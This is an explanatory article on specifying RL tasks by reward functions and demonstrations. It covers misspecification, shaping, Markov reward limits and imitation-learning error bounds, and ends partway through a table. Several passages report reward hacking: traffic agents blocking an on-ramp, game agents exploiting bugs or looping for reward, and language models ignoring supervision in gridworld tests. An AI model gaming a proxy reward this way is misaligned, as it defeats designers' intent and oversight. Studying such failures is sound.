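# Specifying tasks by reward functions and by demonstrations: the limits of each and the effects of combining them

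## Two ways to tell an agent what to do

In machine learning, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes its situation and takes an action. It may steer a car, move a robot arm or write text. Designers have two main ways of specifying its task. They can write a reward function, which is a rule that gives a number to each state or action, and train the agent to maximize the total. Or they can collect demonstrations, which are records of someone or something performing the task, and train the agent on those. A mixed specification uses both for the same task.

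Reward functions and demonstrations are each useful where the other is awkward. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued for demonstrations using the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and a reluctance to change lanes too often. A reward function needs an exact weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently, but they did not believe they could write down the weights with any confidence, and they observed that engineers often adjust such numbers by hand until the behaviour looks right. People teach teenagers to drive by showing them, which is easier than specifying weights. However, a recording of one drive is a poor guide to the next, because the traffic is different each time. Abbeel and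 Ng also note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that a reward function is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task.

### States, policies and returns

Most work on the subject uses a mathematical model called a Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in a state *s* and takes an action *a*, and the environment then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that is relevant to the future. What it includes depends on the task. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car finding its way through a city, for which position, orientation and velocity may be enough, and a racing car, for which the engine, tyres and suspension matter too.

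A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It gives a probability to each action available in each state. The reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) gives one number per step, and the return is the total reward over an episode, or one run of the task. In tasks with no natural end, this total could grow without limit, so researchers multiply a reward *t* steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Only the immediate reward counts when γ is 0, and distant rewards count almost as much as near ones when γ is close to 1.

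Chance usually plays some part in a run, so the figure of interest for a policy is its expected return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write it as

J(π, R) = (1 − γ) × expected value of [ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The factor (1 − γ) only rescales the sum, so that the weights on all the steps add up to 1.

The same quantity has a second form, which separates what the agent does from how anyone scores it. It uses the policy's occupancy measure: how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as a relative frequency of visits, discounted by how far in the future each visit lies. In symbols,

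μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × [ P(s₀ = s, a₀ = a) + γ P(s₁ = s, a₁ = a) + γ² P(s₂ = s, a₂ = a) + … ]

where P stands for probability. Take a robot that spends its first two steps in a corridor and stays in a loading bay from then on, with γ = 0.9. The corridor's share of the occupancy measure is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19, and the bay has the remaining 0.81. Suppose the reward is −1 for each step in the corridor and 0 for each step in the bay. Adding up rewards in order of time gives 0.1 × (−1 − 0.9) = −0.19. Averaging the two rewards over the two shares gives 0.19 × (−1) + 0.81 × 0, which is also −0.19.

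The agreement is no accident. Every term in the sum of rewards belongs to exactly one pair of state and action, so one can group the terms by pair instead of by time, and the group for (*s*, *a*) comes to μ(*s*, *a*) × *R*(*s*, *a*). Therefore

J(π, R) = sum over all s and a of μ(s, a) × R(s, a)

The return is the reward averaged over the occupancy measure. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) splits this calculation into two steps. The first step, from the policy to its occupancy measure, does not involve the reward function. The second, from the occupancy measure to the return, is linear, so doubling every reward doubles the return.

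*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) omits the factor (1 − γ), so its occupancy measure sums to more than 1. It relies on an earlier theorem that each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy. In any state *s* that the policy reaches, the probability that it takes action *a* is μ(*s*, *a*) divided by the sum of μ over all the actions available in *s*. An occupancy measure is thus another description of behaviour, and researchers can use it to measure how closely an agent resembles a demonstrator without a reward function.

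### True reward and proxy reward

A reward function may not match what its designer wants. The true reward is the function that would express what the designer wants, and it is usually unknown. The proxy reward is the one used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of traffic among many human drivers. They define the true reward as the negative of the total commute time of all vehicles. A designer might well choose average speed as the proxy, since higher speeds go with shorter commutes under ordinary human driving. Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward.

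People may know what they want and still be unable to write down the true reward. Abbeel and Ng remark that when they drive, they are perhaps maximising their own personal happiness. This is easy to state in English but hard to express as a function of the states so that a learning algorithm can use it.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes reward design in a way that allows for the designer's errors. The designer has a particular environment in mind and picks a proxy reward function that should lead an agent in that environment to behaviour with a high true reward. In the paper's example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot that must reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where possible. She expects grass and dirt but does not think of lava, which the robot later encounters. Her reward function may be adequate for the places she had in mind.

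### The parcel robot

A smaller case of the same kind allows every calculation by hand. A robot carries parcels across a hall, and each delivery comes down to one choice among the available routes. The state is the hall, the action is the route, and the episode ends when the parcel arrives, so discounting plays no part. Each route has three features: the minutes it takes, whether it passes close to people (0 or 1), and whether it crosses glass on the floor (0 or 1). The true reward is

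R = −(minutes) − 5 × (people) − 20 × (glass)

These weights mean that the designer would accept up to five extra minutes to keep the robot away from people, and up to twenty to keep it off broken glass. The robot learns in a training hall with two routes and later works in a hall with three.

| Hall | Route | Minutes | Close to people | Crosses glass | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 − 5 = −7 |
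| Training | B | 4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Later | C | 3 | 0 | 1 | −3 − 20 = −23 |
| Later | D | 6 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Later | E | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 − 5 = −7 |

B is the better route in the training hall, and D is the best in the later one. E has the same features as A and so the same return. C is fairly quick and keeps clear of people, but it is far worse than any other route. Glass appears only in the later hall. The move from the training hall to the later one is a simple example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations an agent meets in training and those it meets in use.

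With only one choice per episode, the occupancy measure is the share of deliveries that go by each route. Suppose the robot takes A on a quarter of its deliveries in the training hall and B on the rest. Its expected return is 0.25 × (−7) + 0.75 × (−4) = −4.75. Averaging the features first gives the same result. The robot needs 3.5 minutes on average, passes close to people on 0.25 of its deliveries and never crosses glass, and applying the weights to those averages gives −3.5 − 1.25 = −4.75. Abbeel and Ng call such averages the feature expectations of a policy. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies with the same feature expectations have the same expected return, whatever the weights are.

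### Learning from a reward function, and from demonstrations

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a reward function by trial and error. It observes the state, takes an action, receives a reward and adjusts its policy accordingly. Suppose the parcel robot had the true reward and began by taking A and B equally often. Its average return would be −5.5. Route A's return is 1.5 below that average and B's is 1.5 above it, so a typical algorithm would make B somewhat more likely and A less so, repeating this until the robot took B almost every time. Larger problems are harder. Gammelli and colleagues point out that the agent must divide its time between trying unfamiliar actions and using those that have worked so far, and that a reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, as in chess, where the outcome is known only at the end of the game. Trial and error can also be expensive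 or dangerous for a physical robot, which is one reason to train in a simulator. For language models, the reward often comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests, and is then called a verifiable reward.

Behaviour cloning needs neither a reward function nor trial runs. It is supervised learning, which fits a model to labelled examples, with the situation as the input and the demonstrator's action as the label. The demonstrations may come from a person, an existing control program or old logs. Suppose someone has steered the parcel robot through the training hall ten times, taking B nine times and A once, in a hurry. Cloning selects the policy that makes those ten choices most probable. If *p* is the probability of taking B, this means maximising *p*⁹ × (1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 0.9. The cloned robot therefore takes A one time in ten, as the demonstrator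 did, and its expected return is −4.3, whereas always taking B would have given −4. When behaviour cloning is used to train a language model to reproduce example answers, it is called supervised fine-tuning.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains a policy on it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The later algorithm by Abbeel and Ng starts from an arbitrary policy and searches for feature weights under which the demonstrator outperforms it by the widest possible margin. It then trains a new policy on those weights by reinforcement learning, adds that policy to its list, and looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy on the list. It stops when no choice of weights gives the demonstrator more than a small margin ε. At that point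 some mixture of the listed policies has nearly the same feature expectations as the demonstrator, and so nearly the same true return, even if the algorithm never finds the true weights. A reward function can also carry over to places the demonstrator never went. Gammelli and colleagues compare two robots that learn to cross a city quickly from an expert's routes. A cloned robot may learn to turn right at a certain intersection, but it has no basis for choosing a turn at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has inferred a preference for higher speed limits and fewer stop signs can plan a route there. In the parcel robot's case, if minutes count against a route, a demonstrator who always takes B reveals that the penalty for passing close to people outweighs the two minutes saved, though many different penalties would fit that choice equally well. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI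 by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies the approach to language models, fitting a reward function to named properties of a response by comparing demonstrated answers with the model's own.

### What each source leaves out

A reward function and a set of demonstrations carry different information about the same task. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained language models to repair faulty Python programs. A model trained with a verifiable reward, which depended only on whether the repaired program passed its tests, became much better at passing them, but it tended to rewrite the code from scratch, against its instructions. A model trained by supervised fine-tuning on human repairs made small edits like the programmers', but it did not reliably fix the bug. The tests contained no information about what a good repair looks like. The human repairs did, but they indicated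 only implicitly whether a repair was correct.

This suggests combining the two, which should help if one source supplies what the other leaves out. That seems likely for the Python repairs, since each source is strong where the other is weak. It seems less likely for the parcel robot. A designer who had seen only the training hall would have had no particular reason to include glass in the reward function, and a demonstrator working there would never have had to steer around any.

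## Where reward functions fail

### Omissions and wrong weights

A designer concerned with speed might score the parcel robot on minutes alone. Route A then earns −2 and route B earns −4, so the trained robot takes A. This proxy omits the penalty for passing close to people. With that penalty included, A's true return is −7 and B's is still −4, so B is the better route.

Adding that penalty corrects the robot's choice in the training hall. Under the reward −(minutes) − 5 × (people), A earns −7 and B earns −4. Neither route crosses glass, so these are also the true returns, and no test in the training hall could show that anything is missing from the reward. In the later hall, the same function gives −3 to C, −6 to D and −7 to E. The robot takes C, which crosses the glass, for a true return of −23. With a reward based on minutes alone, it would have taken E, for a true return of −7. The more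 complete proxy does much worse because its penalty for people steers the robot away from E, the one quick route that avoids the glass.

Wrong weights can go unnoticed in the same way. Any penalty for people above 2 leads to route B in the training hall, so a penalty of 3 works as well there as the correct 5. In the later hall, a robot with the correct penalty for glass but only 3 for people would take E instead of D, because E scores −5 and D scores −6 under its reward function. This mistake lowers the true return by one point.

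Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sorted errors in proxy rewards into three types. In misweighting, the proxy gives the right considerations the wrong relative importance. In an ontological error, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average speed instead of commute time. In a scope error, it measures the right thing over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets. Pan and colleagues class an omitted consideration, such as the political cost of pandemic restrictions, as an ontological error.

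"The Effects of Reward Misspecification" (Pan et al., 2022) tests nine faulty proxy rewards in four simulated environments: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. The researchers trained agents with neural networks of different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the networks grew. This happened with one of the four proxies that gave the right goals the wrong weights, three of the four that measured a goal by the wrong quantity, and the only one that measured a goal over too narrow a range. Nine hand-built cases are too few to establish how often each type of error does harm.

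The drop was sudden in four of the five cases. On a simulated highway with an on-ramp, the reward again used average speed as a proxy for commute time. Agents with small networks let the cars they controlled merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped those cars on the ramp. The far more numerous vehicles already on the highway no longer had to make room, so average speed rose while the people on the ramp remained stuck. A designer who tested only small networks would not have seen this failure.

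Greater capability was not always harmful. In one version of Riverraid, Pan and colleagues rewarded the plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and treated the ordinary game score as the true reward. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints, so both rewards rose. However, some agents found a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without doing anything.

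These experiments used small networks and are now mainly of historical interest, but they also showed that reward hacking can occur even when the proxy correlates with the true reward. Pan and colleagues computed the correlation between the two over 30 runs of each agent they examined, and it was usually strongly positive, even for agents that hacked. The correlation describes only the sampled behaviour, and training pushes the agent towards behaviour outside that sample. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore define reward hacking for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some base policy. Under their definition, hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true return than the base policy had.

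### When a proxy cannot be hacked

One might hope to write a proxy that is incomplete but safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. They call two reward functions R₁ and R₂ hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J(π, R₁) < J(π′, R₁) and J(π, R₂) > J(π′, R₂)

A proxy reward R₁ and a true reward R₂ are an unhackable pair if no change from one policy to another raises the return under R₁ while lowering it under R₂. A pair is trivially unhackable if both functions rank all policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The theorem states that these are the only unhackable pairs over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random.

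In the later hall, for example, suppose the designer simplifies the true reward to only a penalty of 20 for crossing glass. The true reward ranks D above E and E above C. The proxy ranks D and E equally, both above C. It looks safe because it doesn't reverse any of the true rankings. Now compare a robot that always takes E with one that takes D on 99% of its deliveries and C on 1%. Their true returns are −7 and 0.99 × (−6) + 0.01 × (−23) = −6.17, so the second robot is better. Their proxy returns are 0 and −0.2, so the first robot scores higher.

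The general argument relies on return being linear in the occupancy measure. The shares of C and D describe any policy in this hall, so each policy is a point in a triangle. Across the triangle, each reward function's return rises at a constant rate in a fixed direction. Unless the two returns rise in exactly the same direction, there is a direction in which one rises and the other falls. The start and end of a short step in that direction, from any point inside the triangle, are the two policies that make the pair hackable. The same argument applies to larger problems, which need more dimensions.

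Because the step can be as short as one likes, the theorem still holds when we consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, as Skalse and colleagues prove. It does not hold for a finite set of policies, for which there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three equally valuable rooms. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the third room is unhackable, while one that rewards cleaning the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms.

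The theorem shows that a reversal exists, but not that training will find it or that it will matter. A robot trained on the glass penalty would end up taking D or E, and the worse of these loses one point. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, since it counts every reversal, however small or unlikely. The theorem does rule out an incomplete proxy that stays safe however much it is optimised. Skalse and colleagues conclude that protection has to come from restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation.

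Reward functions learned from data can also fail. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that a sufficiently small error on test data guarantees a good policy. A learned function whose error is low, but not low enough for this guarantee, can still produce a very bad policy, mainly because optimisation takes the agent into situations that were rare in the data.

### Sparse rewards, bonuses and loops

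Sometimes the designer can write down the true reward, such as 1 for success and 0 for anything else, but the agent cannot learn from it. If success takes ten correct moves in a row and four moves are available each time, random exploration succeeds about once in a million attempts, and every failure gets the same reward of 0. Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate progress, which is called reward shaping.

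Suppose the parcel robot starts at S, passes a checkpoint K and delivers at G. Each move reduces the reward by 1, and delivery increases it by 10. To encourage progress, the designer adds a bonus of 3 each time the robot enters K.

| | Original reward | With checkpoint bonus | With a potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from S to K | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Move from K back to S | −1 | −1 | −4 |
| Move from K to G | +9 | +9 | +12 |
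| Direct delivery (S, K, G) | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Each extra lap (K, S, K) | −2 | +1 | −2 |

With the bonus, every lap between S and K adds 1 to the return. A robot that makes a hundred laps before delivering earns 111, and one that never delivers can keep earning forever. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm reported the same problem with a simulated bicycle they were teaching to ride to a goal (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides on reward shaping). They rewarded progress towards the goal but did not penalise riding away from it, and the bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

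Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to give hints without creating loops. The designer assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The last column of the table uses γ = 1 and potentials of 0 at S, 3 at K and 6 at G. The robot still gains 3 by entering K, but it loses 3 by going back, so the total reward for a lap is −2, as it was originally. Every completed delivery gains 6 in total, whatever route the robot took.

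The proof is short. Over a whole run, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) is added once and subtracted once, as is each later term, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The agent cannot change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies does not change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment.

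A good potential estimates how much return the agent can still collect from each state. In one of their experiments, an agent crossed a grid in which 80% of moves went as intended, and the potential was the negative of the remaining distance divided by 0.8. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several common algorithms, the potential has the same effect on learning as starting the agent with those estimates. The method is safe because it gives the agent a better starting point without changing the task, but for the same reason it can't correct the original reward. If that reward omits glass and so leads the agent to it, the shaped reward will too.

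According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successes of reinforcement learning in robotics have relied on bonuses that are simpler than potential-based rewards but, unlike them, can change which policy is best.

### Tasks that depend on the past

In the cases so far, a correct reward function existed. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that some tasks have none if the reward for a step may depend only on that step. Researchers usually make this assumption and call such a function a Markov reward.

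Suppose the parcel robot passes through two doorways on every delivery. The designer does not mind whether it keeps left or right, as long as it does the same at both, so that people can predict where it will go. Let L₂ and R₂ be the rewards for keeping left and right at the second doorway. Keeping left at both earns more than keeping left and then right only if L₂ is greater than R₂. Keeping right at both earns more than keeping right and then left only if R₂ is greater than L₂. No two numbers satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues give a similar example on a grid, where the agent must always move in the same direction and the state records only its position.

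They also devised an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or establishes that none exists, in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, where each task was a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single function that suits them all. This matters when a designer does not know which environment the agent will work in.

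A simple remedy for the doorway problem is to include the robot's first choice in the state. The reward at the second doorway can then depend on whether the two choices match. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that Abel and others later resolved one of their own counterexamples by constructing a richer state. Ng, Harada and Russell had done the same in 1999 for an agent that had to collect numbered flags in order, by recording in the state which flags it already had. However, a richer state makes the problem larger. Abel and colleagues warn that the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that rewards on whole histories may be impractical to learn from.

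Formal languages can describe such tasks more concisely. Linear temporal logic expresses conditions on the order of events, such as visiting the charger before leaving the building. A reward machine tracks which stage of the task the agent has reached and changes the reward accordingly. With either method, the designer must still decide which facts about the past matter.

Other requirements are harder to reduce to a single total. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can reproduce a given ranking of policies. It considers tasks with several objectives, tasks where risk matters as well as the average, and tasks that concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

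### How people write reward functions

Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning advises designers to reward what they want the agent to achieve, not the way they expect it to get there. In practice, however, 92% of the 24 experts surveyed in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error.

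A reward function adjusted in this way can come to suit one learning algorithm and its settings. Booth and colleagues studied this in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it becomes thirsty at random, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues generated 5,196 such functions, trained agents on them and ranked the functions by true score. When they changed the learning rate, the discount factor or the algorithm, the new ranking was largely uncorrelated with the old one. The result of comparing two algorithms on one reward function may therefore depend mostly on which algorithm the designer used while adjusting it.

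They then asked 30 experts to train the best agent they could on this task, choosing the algorithm, the settings and the reward function. Of the 30, 68% overfitted the reward function to their choice of algorithm and settings. More seriously, 53% wrote a reward function whose best policy was significantly different from what they intended, although the task was simple and they knew exactly how it would be scored.

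Booth and colleagues attribute part of this to the experts' misunderstanding of rewards. The experts tended to treat a reward as a rating of how good an action is in a given state, whereas the algorithm maximises the sum of rewards. For example, reaching checkpoint K is good, and its bonus of 3 is modest beside the 10 for a delivery, but the robot can collect the bonus repeatedly. *Inverse Reward Design* treats a written reward function as only evidence of what its designer wants, and these results support that premise.

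Reward functions written by professionals have similar faults. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on training driving agents by reinforcement learning, most of them from leading conferences and journals, and presents eight checks for reward functions. Most of the functions examined, and often all of them, failed the tests in each of the first three checks.

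One of these checks is for shaping that might change the best policy. Knox and colleagues found shaping in 13 of the 19 publications, including rewards for staying near the centre of the lane, for passing other vehicles and for steering straight at all times. One function's penalty for changing lanes usually encourages smooth driving, but it also discourages a car from moving over to avoid a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

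Another check compares the reward function with human judgement on pairs of drives where people agree which is better. The third measures how much risk the function allows. If an agent earned 10 points for a completed trip and lost 1,000 for a collision, it would break even with one collision for every hundred completed trips. Below that rate, driving would score higher than staying parked. Each number may look reasonable by itself, but the accident rate they permit together is clear only after dividing one by the other.

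### Reward hacking by language models

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge about what tasks are usually for. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested whether this knowledge keeps them from exploiting a faulty reward. They converted the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test environments from 2017, into text. Five of the nine environments have both an observed reward, which serves as the proxy, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designer wanted. Four models released in 2025 each played 100 episodes of up to 50 steps. The prompts gave the models the grid, their own identity and the available actions, but did not describe the goal or the reward.

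| Environment | GPT-5-mini: observed | GPT-5-mini: hidden | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: observed | Qwen3-235B-Thinking: hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent Supervisor | 28.1 | 13.4 | 25.8 | 12.3 |
| Tomato Watering | 13.3 | 3.4 | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Sokoban | 41.2 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 22.8 |
| Boat Race | 9.4 | 12.7 | 24.1 | 48.4 |
| Safe Interruptibility | −33.4 | −17.8 | −1.6 | 41.3 |

Observed reward was higher than hidden reward in 11 of the 20 combinations of the four models and the environments. In the Absent Supervisor environment, every model took the short way through a hazardous area whether or not a supervisor was present.

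Scores alone can mislead. In Boat Race, the agent earns reward for stepping on arrow tiles that mark a circuit. GPT-5-mini's hidden score was slightly higher than its observed score, yet in an episode that Çağatan and Zhao inspected, it had stopped following the circuit by step 36 and was moving back and forth between two cells to collect the same reward, as in the checkpoint loop. In Safe Interruptibility, Qwen3-235B-Thinking got a high hidden score for not resisting shutdown, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and had walked into it on purpose.

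An agent that does not know the goal may miss it without exploiting anything. Çağatan and Zhao tested this possibility in Boat Race by telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct, which answers without extended reasoning, to complete laps. Its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0, still far below the 48.4 that the Thinking version scored without being told the goal. They conclude that ambiguity is not the main cause of the failure, but the 31-point gain suggests that it was a large part of the cause for this model.

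They also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the observed reward. That reward rose, but the hidden reward did not improve and sometimes fell. The models were already competent enough to find a locally rewarding strategy quickly, and they settled on it before trying the safer ones. Prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve the problem.

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses rewards for answers to questions or for working code, and results from 2026 on these rewards conflict. According to *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026), some researchers found that training with verifiable rewards works well despite errors in the checks. In one experiment, training with up to 20% noise in the checks ended within a point of training with clean checks. Another experiment suggested that the wrong programs a trained model submits are ones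 it already produced before training. Other researchers, however, found that training amplified even a very small amount of hacking.

Li and colleagues looked for the cause in a model of about 100,000 parameters, small enough to compute exactly. For each of 64 multiplication questions, the automatic check accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer. They varied only how many questions shared the same wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong. Training cut this to 2.5% when each question had a different wrong answer. When all 64 questions shared one, the average after training was 16%, with wide variation between runs. At a higher learning rate, all ten runs with the shared wrong answer ended well above the starting level.

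This happens because the model uses the same parameters for all the questions, so rewarding or rejecting a wrong answer on one question changes how likely the model is to give it on the others. If a wrong answer is accepted on only one question, training on the other 63 makes it less likely. The number of errors in a check therefore matters less than whether the model can use the same error across many tasks. In this experiment, two repairs that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 percentage points apart. This has not yet been shown for large models writing code, but a flaw that lets any program pass its tests would be the kind that training amplifies.

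### What rewards make possible

Designers still use reward functions despite these failures because a reward can specify a result that nobody knows how to produce. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of rewarding an agent for curing cancer. The designer has to be able to recognise a cure but does not need to know how to find one.

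The best-known example comes from the game of Go. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including David Silver's recollections of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that played Lee Sedol in 2016. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge, although players learn to make this type of move on the third or fourth. Some observers thought the operator had made a mistake, but the move helped AlphaGo win the game. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, learned by playing against itself for 40 days. It rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study.

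Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules define winning exactly, so the proxy reward is the true reward. An unforeseen strategy that earns more reward is therefore a better strategy. On the simulated highway, the same kind of search led to stopping cars on the ramp, which raises the proxy reward, average speed. Dharna and colleagues note that, in general, a single optimisation process produces both discoveries and exploits.

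Marklund and colleagues argue that a flawed reward function becomes more dangerous as agents become more capable. They model a designer whose true reward is too complex to write down and an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed proxy for outcomes. Under their conditions, random or simple behaviour is harmless because serious damage takes skill. An agent of limited capability can still produce valuable results from the proxy, but a sufficiently capable one causes catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about the true reward. The proof assumes that nobody corrects the proxy, whereas in most known cases of reward hacking the designers noticed the behaviour and changed the reward. It also applies only to objectives that score outcomes. Marklund and colleagues put training an agent to imitate human actions, which evaluates the actions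 themselves, in a separate category.

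## Where demonstrations fail

An agent trained by behaviour cloning only copies demonstrations, so it has no proxy reward to exploit, but it can still fail when it copies imperfectly or meets situations the demonstrator never faced. Inferring the demonstrator's aim, as in inverse reinforcement learning, is difficult because many aims can lead to the same behaviour.

### How small errors compound

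Supervised learning relies on training examples resembling the cases the model will meet in use. A spam filter roughly satisfies this condition, since its decision about one message has no effect on the next. A cloned driver doesn't satisfy it, because its steering affects the next camera image. If it steers slightly too far left, the next image shows a car too far left, and recordings of a good driver contain few such images. The clone is therefore more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from its training data.

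Suppose that a clone has a 1% chance of error at each step and that the task takes 100 steps. If it can recover from each error immediately, one step goes wrong on average. Now suppose that it can never recover, so that every action after the first error is also wrong. Step *t* is then right only if the clone has made no error up to that point, which has probability 0.99^t. The expected number of wrong steps is

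(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

Longer tasks make this much worse. With an error rate of 0.1%, doubling the length of a task from 100 steps to 200 nearly quadruples the number of steps that go wrong, from about 4.9 to about 18.8.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived a bound that grows with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it for a task of *T* steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the average probability that the clone's action differs from the demonstrator's, in the situations that the demonstrator meets. Then

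cost of the clone ≤ cost of the demonstrator + T²ε

The bound is quadratic in *T* because the chance of at least one error in a run is at most *T*ε, and a run with an error has at most *T* added to its cost. In the example with a 1% error rate, the bound allows 100 extra wrong steps, well above the actual 37. However, Ross and colleagues point to problems in which the extra cost does grow quadratically.

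The bound improves if errors are recoverable. Let *u* be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most *uT*ε, which grows only in proportion to *T* if *u* does not depend on *T*. This bound holds only if ε is the error rate in the situations the clone meets, but ordinary cloning trains it only on situations the demonstrator met.

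### DAgger

Ross and colleagues designed an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", to fill this gap. The demonstrator first performs the task, and the algorithm trains a clone to imitate the recorded actions. The clone then performs the task, and the demonstrator supplies the action they would have taken in each situation the clone reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the earlier data, trains a new clone on all of it, and repeats the process with the new clone.

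Researchers tested DAgger on the racing game Super Tux Kart, using a track that floats in space, so a kart can fall off at any point. A person demonstrated the steering. Ordinary behavioral cloning did not improve with more recorded laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and showed little about how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, with one lap of new data per round, the kart never fell off.

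In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The clone often got stuck right against an obstacle because no demonstration had started from that position. Under DAgger, the planner supplied the correct action for these positions, and the clone learned to free itself.

DAgger needs a demonstrator to be available throughout training and to choose the right action in situations the clone has reached. A planning program can do this easily, but a person may find it tedious. With a real car, the clone would have to reach dangerous situations on the road before anyone could label its mistakes.

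### When longer tasks do no extra harm

For these reasons, most imitation still uses a fixed set of recordings. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) examines whether the quadratic penalty is unavoidable with fixed recordings. It analyses cloning that minimises the logarithmic loss, which means making the demonstrated actions as probable as possible, as with the parcel robot.

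They analyze complete runs instead of single steps. A clone that errs on 1% of steps departs from the demonstrator at least once in about 63% of 100-step runs, and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of matching ten complete demonstrations. If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same situation, a learner that accepts only clones that match all ten will almost certainly reject this one. Longer demonstrations therefore provide more evidence against bad copies, which can offset the greater opportunity for error.

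The reward and the type of policy determine whether it does so fully. The table shows how the guaranteed shortfall in return grows with the length *T* when the demonstrator is deterministic.

| | One rule for all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward has a fixed range | No growth | Proportional to *T* |
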